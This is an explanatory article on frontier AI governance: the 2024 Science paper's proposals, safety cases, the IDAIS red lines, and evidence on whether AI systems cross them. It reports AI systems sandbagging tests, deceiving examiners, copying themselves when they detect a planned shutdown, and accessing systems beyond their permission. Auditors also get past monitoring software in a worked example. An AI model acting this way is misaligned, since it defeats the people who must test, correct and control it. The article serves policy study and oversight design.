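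The signers could also answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. With the illustrative figures, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, even without counting future generations. People accept this kind of reasoning when they insure a house that will almost certainly not burn down. But fire insurers can calculate premiums from records of thousands of fires, while estimates of the chance of losing control over AI rest only on the judgements of experts, who disagree widely.

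## What did the 2024 Science paper ask governments and companies to do?

Experts who disagree so widely about the danger will struggle to agree on a law. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" therefore proposed rules whose strictness depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do, so that legislators don't have to decide first which forecast is right. This idea is missing from the draft published seven months earlier.

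### From preprint to journal

That draft, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), appeared online on 24 October, a week before governments met at Bletchley. It had 24 authors. TIME reported that its proposals closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. Russell told the magazine that governments had accepted that the risks were real and were now asking researchers what to do. The paper's cautiously optimistic tone attracted Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had not signed the earlier open letters. In a policy supplement, the group called for a licensing system and for regulators to have the power to audit developers and pause their work, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*.

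The *Science* version followed on 20 May 2024, after peer review and one day before the next summit opened in Seoul. Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision, had become the 25th author. His co-author Philip Torr wanted governments to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments", as the University of Oxford quoted him, and the group's own proposals had become more concrete since October:

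| Subject | Main text, October 2023 | *Science*, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | One list of five problems | Two lists with nine problems in all |
| Registration | Models | Key information on frontier systems and their datasets, throughout their life cycle |
| Outside testing | Regulators have access before deployment | Outside auditors have full access from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | Absent | On developers, who must argue that their systems are safe enough |
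| Automatic tightening | Absent, though safety standards would depend on capabilities | At capability milestones |
| Emergency powers | Pause development | Halt development and deployment, and restrict what systems may do on their own |

Bengio and colleagues added the burden of proof early, in a revised draft that still had the old title and the original 24 authors. They wanted companies to show that their plans kept risk below an acceptable level.

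### Nine research problems and a third of the budget

Regulators would need tools that nobody has built yet, so the paper deals with research before it gets to law. Bengio and colleagues think five problems need breakthroughs before anyone can build reliably safe systems:

- overseeing systems that are good enough to fool their examiners, for example with false but convincing answers;
- making systems behave predictably in new situations, which bigger models do better in some respects and worse in others;
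- understanding how models reach their decisions, since developers can so far only test large ones by trial and error;
- reducing bias and taking account of the values of the many populations that AI will affect;
- preparing for failures so far seen only in theory or in the laboratory, such as a system that takes control of the channel supplying its training rewards.

Four more problems concern governing AI and limiting the damage when other protections fail. Researchers need better tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to tell whether a system would be inclined to use them. They also need to assess how a capability would play out in a society with many weak points, and to develop defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological threats and influence operations. Bengio and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually get around defences made by people, so defenders will need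 AI too. Those defensive systems must also be safe, which raises the first group of problems again.

The paper calls on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on these problems and on ethical use. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one, according to The Logic, while their co-author Gillian Hadfield called a third "the minimum". The paper also suggests that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

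Bengio and colleagues don't explain the figure of a third. The proposal would also be hard to enforce because they don't define what counts as safety spending. For instance, work that makes a chatbot follow instructions better makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could probably get much of the way to a third by relabelling existing projects.

### What would regulators be able to see?

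Bengio and colleagues want the rules applied by national institutions with strong technical expertise and the authority to act quickly. They say these institutions need far more money and talent than almost any existing plan would give them. The University of Oxford noted that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

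Developers would register each frontier system with these institutions and keep the entry up to date from development onwards. They would also report incidents, so that a regulator could spot a failure that recurs at several companies. Whistleblower protection would help regulators learn what companies leave out of their reports, since employees are often the only people who know about a problem before release.

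Regulators would also monitor the use of supercomputers. The natural procedure, which Bengio and colleagues don't describe, is for data-centre operators to report very large training runs and for the regulator to compare those reports with the register. This should work fairly well for the first companies to reach a given capability, because they need enormous machines, but less well for those who follow. The paper reports trends in chips and algorithms that together make a given result about 3.5 times cheaper each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $2 million, and a regulator who looked only at the largest computers would miss it.

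The most intrusive request from Bengio and colleagues is that outside auditors get *white-box access* from the start of development, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Auditors would work on site and could *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning matters because a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to, and a little extra training can remove the refusal. Most companies would rather not give outsiders this access to their most valuable secrets, and Bengio and colleagues don't explain how to protect those secrets.

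In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An audit just before release would have come too late, which shows why it matters to start auditing early.

### How a safety case works

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk within a stated limit. British regulators introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and Bengio and colleagues cite its use in aviation, medical devices and defence software. The developer writes the case, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

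Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketched one for an imaginary model. It has four parts:

1. The *objective* is a limit on risk. In the sketch, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million.
2. The *argument* is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks every capability on a list of *red lines*, which are behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have or show.
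3. The *evidence* includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much better it could become after release.
4. The *scope* says when the case expires. This one allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. After that the developer must write a new case.

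For a more dangerous model, the developer would have to argue that safeguards prevent harm, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Developers would have to rely heavily on argument to show that they meet the limit of one in ten million, because operating experience alone can't realistically show it. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would need about 30 million years of operation without an accident to be 95% confident that the limit was met. Aircraft makers can justify very low risk estimates by reasoning from the design, since they know how the parts fail. Frontier developers can't do this because they don't understand their models well enough.

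In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly object that most proposed safety cases for frontier AI consist of looking for problems at release and not finding any. In other industries, a safety case covers the decisions that made the system safe, from early design until it goes out of service. Engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting a bird, for example, but such tests are one step among many. Without the other steps, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has already decided to do. The *Science* paper's proposal avoids part of this criticism because it would bring in auditors from the beginning.

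A government could instead write specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Buhl and colleagues think such rules would quickly go out of date for frontier AI, whereas a safety case lets the company, which knows its system best, choose the method. But they acknowledge that rules are easier for the public to check and leave officials less room to do favours. They also found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe they do. Under the *Science* proposal, governments would check the company's claims by setting the risk limits, employing experts and auditors to review each case, running their own tests, and holding developers liable for safety claims that turn out to be false.

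### Liability, licences and the power to halt

Bengio and colleagues would make developers and owners legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. These include harms that foreseeably come from releasing a powerful system whose behaviour the developer can't predict. Otherwise, a company would have a better defence in court the less it understood its model. Liability is still a weak protection against extreme risks, because a company can't pay more than it owns and the courts may not survive a large enough disaster.

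"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" calls on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control. Governments should also be able to restrict these systems' autonomy in important social roles, control who has access to them, and halt their development and deployment until adequate protections exist. Developers would also need security that can withstand hackers working for a foreign state. Otherwise, a halt could achieve very little, because a foreign intelligence service that had copied the model could continue the work.

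Licensing was the most disputed of these measures in 2023. Critics said it would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio told TIME that this was "completely false", because only the developers of the largest and most capable models would need a licence. He's right about ordinary start-ups, but a new company trying to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would also need a licence, and the cost could be a real obstacle.

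Laws take time, so Bengio and colleagues want the big companies to make *if-then commitments* in the meantime. These are promises to take a named safety measure if a named capability is found. The idea was already in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first pilot of such a policy to September 2023. Bengio and colleagues ask that outsiders scrutinise the commitments and that regulators draw on the best of them for rules that bind everyone. They don't regard promises as a substitute for law; Russell said the paper "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

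In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards, eWeek reported. OpenAI chose when to pause, but under the *Science* proposal a regulator could have ordered the halt and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### Why rules should tighten automatically

Some of the measures above are much more burdensome than others, and imposing all of them on today's systems would be hard to justify to anyone who thinks AI progress is about to stall. Bengio and colleagues call for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect without a new vote if AI advances quickly, and would relax if progress slows.

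Suppose one legislator expects AI systems that can carry out major cyberattacks on their own within five years, and another doesn't expect them for fifty. They would disagree about when strict security rules should start, but both could vote for a law that applies the rules once a system demonstrates the ability. The first legislator would get the rules in time, and the second would expect no burden from them for decades. Safety cases have the same advantage, because it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do much.

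Parliament can also debate automatic rules before a dangerous capability appears. If it waited, the debate would take place just as the capability became valuable to the companies lobbying against the rules.

This compromise won't win over everyone, because it settles only disagreements about *when* capabilities will arrive. Someone who expects rapid but harmless progress has good reason to vote against the law. Even people who doubt that progress will be rapid must accept some requirements now, since registration and testing have to start before any milestone is reached. Still, the approach has some unlikely support: Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*.

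### One model's path through the scheme

The paper gives no worked example and no numerical thresholds, so the following model, Heron, and all its figures are invented.

A company registers Heron in January, before training begins, and describes the data and the computers it will use. The data-centre operator reports the same training run separately, and the regulator checks that the two accounts match.

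The regulator measures hacking ability with a simulated ten-stage attack on a well-defended network. The red line is completing all ten stages without human help. Stricter duties begin at five stages, the *early-warning threshold*. In March, auditors test a partly trained version of Heron, which completes two stages. The company argues in its safety case that Heron is too weak to do serious damage, and the regulator accepts this for a limited amount of further training.

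In June, Heron completes four stages in the ordinary test. The auditors then fine-tune a copy on hacking exercises, and the copy completes six. That passes the threshold, which automatically triggers two duties. The company must protect Heron against state-level hackers, and it must replace its safety case, since it can no longer claim that the model is too weak.

The new case relies on software that monitors Heron and blocks attacks. The auditors get past it in 3 of 50 attempts, so the regulator rejects the case and halts training and internal use. The company spends four months on better safeguards. When the auditors can no longer get past them, the regulator accepts a revised case and training resumes. If Heron later breaks into a hospital's network in a way the safety case had ruled out, the company is liable.

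### What if the tests miss something?

Heron triggered the stricter duties only because the auditors thought to fine-tune it on hacking exercises. On the ordinary test alone, it would have scored four and training would have continued. The scheme's weak point is that its triggers depend on evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues themselves say can't reliably rule out a capability.

A reassuring test result may prove little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in ten models of a certain size has a dangerous capability, and that a test detects it 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability and the test misses 30 of them. The other 900 pass because they are harmless. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 930 chance of being dangerous, or about 3%. Three tests would reduce this to about 0.3% if their errors were independent. But if a model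 recognises tests and deliberately does badly, all three may miss the capability, and the chance stays close to 3%.

Bengio and colleagues have two answers. One is to leave large safety margins, as the regulator did by setting Heron's threshold at five stages when the red line was ten. Some harmless models will then trigger the strict rules. A model that would never have got beyond six stages is still delayed by months, and the people who would have benefited from it have to wait. Better tests would allow smaller margins, so companies also have a commercial reason to pay for research on evaluation.

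Bengio and colleagues also want companies to bear the burden of proving that their systems are safe, which gives them a reason to improve weak tests instead of benefiting from them. This helps, but the company's evidence still comes largely from the same imperfect tests, and officials still have to judge it. Bengio and colleagues doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to evaluate these systems reliably, and a government without that expertise may also miss flaws in a safety case.

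The burden of proof could also become, in practice, a ban close to the one that the superintelligence statement demanded in 2025. If nobody can write a sound safety case for a very capable system, an honest regulator has to refuse every application until someone can. Bengio and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that "extreme governance measures" would be necessary if safety remains too difficult. Faced with such a ban, legislators who voted for the triggers because they expected never to need them might try to repeal them.

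These drawbacks don't make the scheme worse than relying on tests alone. When a test misses a dangerous capability, margins give regulators a chance to intervene before anyone is hurt. But until the tests improve, the scheme can't be safe without these drawbacks, and its supporters should say so when they present it as a compromise.

### Checklist of the measures

1. Companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
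2. Governments set up well-funded expert institutions that can act quickly and help to reach international agreements.
3. Developers register frontier systems and their datasets and keep the information current.
4. Developers report incidents.
5. The law protects whistleblowers.
6. Regulators monitor model development and supercomputer use.
7. Outside auditors get on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access from the start of development.
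8. Requirements tighten automatically when AI reaches capability milestones.
9. Developers carry the burden of proof and make safety cases, while governments set the risk limits.
10. Developers and owners are liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
11. Governments are ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems.
12. Governments are ready to restrict the autonomy of such systems in key social roles.
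13. Governments are ready to halt development and deployment.
14. Governments are ready to require access controls and security against state-level hackers.
15. Until regulations are complete, companies publish detailed if-then commitments and let independent experts examine them.

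## What red lines did the International Dialogues on AI Safety propose?

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and his co-authors wanted rules that tighten at capability milestones, but they left others to define the milestones. Many of the same scientists had begun that work two months earlier, when they signed a list of five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. IDAIS has now produced five statements, and those after Beijing are partly attempts to turn the list into something governments could enforce.

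### A warning from Oxford

The first dialogue took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, and some signed a statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, the AI institute that Zhang Ya-Qin founded at Tsinghua University. The signatories warned that coordinated global action was critical to stop uncontrolled AI development "from posing unacceptable risks to humanity". The wording comes from *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

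The signers wrote that governments, especially those of the leading AI countries, had a responsibility to restrain reckless competition. They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, months before the *Science* paper repeated the request. But they did not list what an AI system must never do.

### Five lines from Beijing

The Beijing meeting produced that list in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers called it "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later dialogues. The five lines are:

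1. *Autonomous replication or improvement.* An AI system must not be able to copy itself or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
2. *Power seeking.* An AI system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. *Weapons.* AI systems must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Nor may they breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
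4. *Cyberattacks.* An AI system must not be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
5. *Deception.* An AI system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other lines.

On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" about the lines. The agreement was probably due partly to the list's vague adverbs, since people who disagree about how much power an AI system should have can still agree that it shouldn't have an undue amount.

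### Could anyone test for them?

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between unacceptable applications, capabilities and behaviours. The Beijing list mixes capabilities and behaviours. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern capabilities, because a system breaks them just by being able to do these things. The line on power seeking concerns a behaviour. The weapons line is harder to classify, because how much a system helps people design a weapon depends on the people as well as the system.

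A regulator can enforce a red line on AI capabilities before anyone gets hurt, but such a line also forbids systems whose owners would use the capability for good. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a report series from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that the skills that help attackers exploit software flaws also help defenders find and fix them. A red line on behaviour would still allow defenders to use such systems, but a regulator could see a breach only after the system had misbehaved, possibly outside the laboratory.

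Each red line also contains at least one word that a tester would have to replace with a measurement. The signers did not supply these measurements, so the ones in the table are only suggestions.

| Red line | What it concerns | Wording to pin down | What a tester might measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Capability | "approval and assistance" | How often the system sets up a working copy, or trains a better system, with no human help |
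| Power seeking | Behaviour | "unduly" | Money, accounts and permissions it acquires beyond what its task needs |
| Weapons | Effect on users | "substantially" | How much better people do on a harmless stand-in task with the system than without it |
| Cyberattacks | Capability | "serious" | Attacks it completes alone on a simulated network, and what they would cost a real victim |
| Deception | Capability | "consistently" | How often examiners misjudge a system whose true abilities someone else knows |

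"Serious" is the easiest of these words to define precisely. A loss of $1 million could close a small clinic but barely affect a large bank, and someone would have to decide how many cancelled operations are equivalent to that sum. Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but a regulator could choose one and apply it.

Judging whether an AI system helps "substantially" requires a comparison with what people can do without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of untrained people complete a difficult laboratory task using only the internet and 6% complete it with an AI system's help. The system triples the success rate, but 94% still fail. If 100 dangerous groups were trying something equally hard, the expected number of successes would rise from two to six. If only one group were trying, it would rise by 0.04. Whether the help is substantial therefore depends partly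 on how many people want to do harm, which no laboratory can measure.

The tester must also choose what to compare the system with. A company might argue that its new model adds little to what people can already do with last year's models. If each of ten successive models raised the success rate by a tenth over the one before, the rate would end up about 2.6 times as high, even though no single model made a substantial difference. Comparing every model with the internet alone would capture the total increase.

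"Unduly" is the hardest word to replace. A tester could ask an AI agent to book flights on a mock company network, leave an administrator's password where the agent can find it, and count how often the agent uses it. That works because the task shows which permissions the agent needs, but there is no such baseline for influence. An assistant that 100 million people consult has gained a lot of influence by being useful, and whether that is too much is a political question. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a 2026 comment from Tsinghua, Dong calls it naive to think that verification can take politics out of the technology entirely, and lists where to place red lines among the matters in dispute.

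The wording on self-improvement leaves unclear whether an AI system would need both human approval and human assistance, or only one of them. This ambiguity has become more important as companies automate their research. A company might approve a project in which an AI system develops its successor over several months with no further human help. If the red line requires both, it forbids full automation of AI research even when the company wants it. If either is enough, the company's approval at the start would satisfy it.

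A smaller problem with the treaty clause is that an AI system can't literally violate the weapons conventions, because only states can join them. The signers presumably meant that AI systems must not help people do what the treaties prohibit. All five red lines are rules for AI systems, which a court can't fine. Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose red lines that also constrain the people and organisations involved. (Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Beijing statement.) A law based on the Beijing list would need to do the same, for example by specifying who is responsible when a third party removes the safeguards from a model that anyone can download.

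The Beijing signers knew the red lines were unfinished and called for methods to make them testable before there was a meaningful risk of an AI system crossing them. More than a year later, that work was far from complete. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), Zhang was still calling for investment in research to define red lines.

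### Why the deception line protects the others

Regulators learn whether a system has crossed a red line mostly from tests and the developer's evidence, but a system that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. It could hide its ability to copy itself, or its skill with weapons and cyberattacks. If a system can reliably mislead regulators, passing tests for the other four red lines doesn't show that it has stayed within them.

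The deception red line covers only a consistent ability to mislead designers or regulators about the other four dangers. A chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund doesn't cross it, and neither does a system that occasionally confuses an examiner. The line doesn't require the system to intend to mislead anyone, which makes it easier to apply because nobody has a reliable test for a model's intentions.

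Testing for a breach is difficult because a system that is good at deceiving examiners may also deceive those testing for deception. One way to address this is for one team to train several models to hide a known ability and for another team to look for it. If the second team finds the ability in 18 of 20 models, for example, it has some reason to trust its methods. This evidence is indirect, because an ability that people deliberately hid may be easier to find than one a system learned to hide during training.

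### The Beijing enforcement plan

As a first step, the signers wanted countries to immediately require developers to register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability. Registration would let each government know about the most advanced AI within its borders and stop people from distributing or running dangerous models.

Developers would then have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines. The signers suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A test covers only the cases someone tried, while a proof would cover every case that meets its assumptions. It's hard to see how anyone could prove a theorem about "undue" influence, so in practice most of the evidence would come from tests.

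In the most ambitious part of the plan, regulators in each country would adopt requirements that match a global standard, and countries that failed an international audit of those requirements would lose access to global markets. Because the audit would examine regulations rather than each model, inspectors would have far less to do and companies would have fewer secrets to reveal. A company in a country with lax rules would have a commercial reason to lobby for stricter ones.

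The threat of losing market access would probably work well on small countries that depend on exports. It would work much less well on the United States and China, which have the leading developers and huge markets of their own. Other countries might well decide they need American or Chinese AI more than they need the standard. The threat also would not affect systems that never reach a market, such as military models or models a company uses only for its own research. IDAIS is too optimistic in describing market access as "effectively preventing" the development and deployment of systems that breach red lines.

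### What did Venice add?

The Venice dialogue in September 2024 focused on enforcing the five Beijing red lines, IT-Online reported. Participants added no new lines and devoted most of their statement to enforcement mechanisms. They acknowledged that scientists still needed to build more agreement about risks and red lines.

Their most useful idea was the *early-warning threshold*, a measured capability level, set below a red line, at which stricter duties begin. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would submit a safety case, and states "could require that independent experts approve" it before further training or deployment, according to the text in AGORA. The signers used stronger wording for regular testing and independent audits, saying that states *should* mandate them.

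The signers asked for a safety case with a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. The safety case would also cover the developer's organisation, including whether its staff have incentives to ignore problems. After release, automatic checks would test whether the assumptions behind the case still held, and would shut the model down if someone used it in a setting the case did not cover. The signers also suggested that AI engineers have a personal duty to protect the public interest, as doctors and lawyers do.

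The second addition was a set of emergency agreements between states. Each country would give an authority the power to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on registration, incident reporting, *tripwires* (warning signs that set off an agreed response) and a joint contingency plan. The signers wanted these preparations made however quickly AI develops, because it would be too late to negotiate them during an emergency.

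Third, the signers proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to develop ways of checking governments' claims about AI without exposing secrets. If one government promises that none of its companies is training a model above a certain size, another will want to check, but neither wants foreign inspectors to copy its technology. Possible methods include independent audits, software that records what developers did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. States and philanthropists in many countries would pay, so that no single government controlled the research.

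Futurism complained that the Venice statement emphasized remedies but was "relatively vague" about what the risks are and how they might arise. That's a fair criticism of the statement on its own, though the signers referred readers to the Beijing list.

### From a sentence to a consequence

The ban on self-replication shows how the Beijing and Venice proposals fit together. The test and all the figures here are invented.

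This red line forbids a system that can copy itself without human approval and assistance. To test whether a model can do this, an institute builds a sealed network with a pretend cloud-computing company and gives the model four tasks: obtain the files that it consists of, rent a server, start a working copy there, and keep the copy running when an administrator tries to remove it.

The tester then has to decide what "able" means. A system that succeeds in only 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so the institute sets the red line at a 1% success rate for the whole sequence. Checking this takes a lot of work, because the model would have to fail about 300 times in a row before the tester could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 1%.

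Testing only the whole sequence would give little warning. Suppose a model manages each of the first three tasks 90% of the time but always fails the last one, so its overall success rate is zero. If its successor manages the last task half the time, the overall rate jumps to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 36%, far beyond the red line. The institute can avoid this surprise by scoring the tasks separately and placing the early-warning threshold at, say, three tasks out of four. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, describes a similar approach of testing "precursors", the skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous.

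Under the Venice proposal, the model that fails only the last task has passed the threshold. Its developer would have to submit a safety case, which might rely on storing the model's files where the model can't reach them. If the government had given independent experts a veto, training could not continue until they approved the case. If the developer carried on and the successor crossed the red line, the Beijing plan would let the regulator stop anyone from running it. A government that refused to act would risk failing the international audit, and its companies could then lose their foreign customers.

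The wording also leaves regulators to decide whether the line applies to the model alone or to the model together with its security. In the example, a model that can't reach its own files fails the first task, however skilled it is at the others. Judging the two together rewards companies for good security, but the result no longer holds if someone steals the files.

### Shanghai: from future danger to present evidence

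In the statement from the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, the signers wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as quoted in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Earlier dialogues had mostly described such risks as future ones. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement.

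The statement, also called the Shanghai Consensus, makes three requests. Developers of frontier AI should provide assurance that their systems are safe, countries should commit to red lines on behaviour that others can verify, and funders should invest in AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI acknowledges that much of this repeats earlier statements. The shift in emphasis to verifiable behaviour is still significant, because a government could accept a red line on what AI systems do without giving up every system that has a dangerous skill. The Beijing wording had not offered that option on cyberattacks.

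The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the dialogue, separately published a risk framework with Concordia AI that sets red lines and early-warning indicators, much as the Venice signers had proposed. The laboratory then used the framework to evaluate 18 models. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and deception, along with two dangers missing from the Beijing list, mass persuasion and collusion between AI systems. Concordia AI's list of the areas covered by the framework does not include power seeking, the most vaguely worded Beijing red line.

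### London: the attackers are people

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about misuse. Its signers forecast that "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They counted anyone from a criminal group to a single person as a non-state actor. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

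They based this on what AI systems could already do. Frontier systems were completing coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attack that once needed a well-funded team, such as shutting down a hospital or a power grid, might soon need little more than access to the right model.

The London signers asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing and a delay before release. They wanted a "legal compact" to make these thresholds binding, rather than relying on voluntary promises alone. During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model and fix the flaws it found. Delay matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because a developer can't recall them after release.

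In 2024, the signers wrote in the Beijing statement that no AI system should be able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. Two years later, in London, they recommended identity checks and discussed who should have access to "models with the most advanced cyberattack capabilities". The London measures assume that such models will exist, and controlling access to them is a much more modest aim than prohibiting the capability. The measures don't necessarily contradict the earlier red line, which the signers did not withdraw, because a model could help a human attacker without being able to act alone.

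The signers expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They reported that frontier systems were outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting, which matches UK AISI's published findings. But they judged that by mid-2025 these systems had helped non-experts with at most "some steps of laboratory work". They wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also proposed removing the most dangerous biological information from the training data of open-weight models, though they admitted that this would only slow its spread. For oversight, they suggested levels of control like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and early access for the authorities to the riskiest systems.

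Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears only in a closing warning. The signers had good reason to concentrate on attackers, since a threat that might arise within a year is easier to act on. Washington and Beijing may also find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than to accept limits on their own companies.

The Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar timetable in June 2026, warning that the public would have broad access to advanced AI hacking capabilities within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. This supports the scientists' forecast, but the agencies were probably judging by the same few models, so it isn't fully independent evidence. The forecast will also be hard to judge when its year ends in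 April 2027, because the signers did not say which state-level capabilities they meant or how many groups would need to have them.

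## Have AI systems crossed any of these red lines?

In July 2026, three months after the London signers warned about attackers using AI, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company's servers without any person telling them to. Whether this crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, as it appears to have, depends on the line's exact wording. Whether the evidence shows that AI systems have crossed the other four lines also depends on their wording.

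### Copying itself

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI systems had crossed the self-replication red line, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then reported a larger test in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They combined 32 language models, mainly open-weight ones, with software that let each model type commands on a computer. They told each system to replicate itself, without explaining how, and gave it ten attempts. An attempt succeeded only if it left a separate copy running on another virtual machine and answering messages.

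Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded in copying themselves. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 70% for one with 123 billion. In a separate staged scenario, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being asked.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on similar tasks and found little risk. Pan and colleagues reasonably complain that the companies published too little about their set-ups for others to repeat the tests. But the Fudan systems also had an easier task, because their files were already on the local machine, whereas a closed model would have to steal its own files from its developer's servers. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's servers and would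 stop working when the company turned them off.

UK AISI tests the separate skills with a benchmark called *RepliBench*. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's tasks. UK AISI found that two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and staying there. These averages don't measure how often a model would complete the whole sequence. A model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four in only 13% of attempts, if the stages were independent.

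The UK AI Security Institute uses the benchmark mainly to show that a model can't replicate itself, since failure on the component tasks is good evidence of inability. It does not claim that passing all of them guarantees that a model could actually replicate. The institute adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a perfect score would not show that a model would try. By late 2025, it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

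In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, made the task harder by requiring the models to break into the next computer before copying anything to it. *AI Agents Can Self-Replicate Across Networks. Here's What the Data Actually Shows* (Basckeira, 2026) reports success rates of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for both GPT-5.4 and a small open-weight Qwen model. The best rate a year earlier was 6%.

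Palisade had planted the weaknesses that the models exploited. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study, compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thought that a real company would notice 100 gigabytes of model files crossing its network each time the model hacked a new machine. Palisade doesn't have the files of Claude or GPT-5.4, which their owners keep secret, so those two models were presumably copying some other model. Only the Qwen result would then be self-replication in the strict sense.

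Under the Beijing red line, no system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers approved the copying by asking for it, but they didn't help with it. If the line requires both, some open-weight models have crossed it. If approval alone is enough, the instructed copies didn't break the rule, but the line concerns what a system is able to do, and an instruction doesn't make a model more capable. Providing an easy target could count as assistance, though that seems too broad a reading for the Fudan test, where the systems had to work out and carry out every step.

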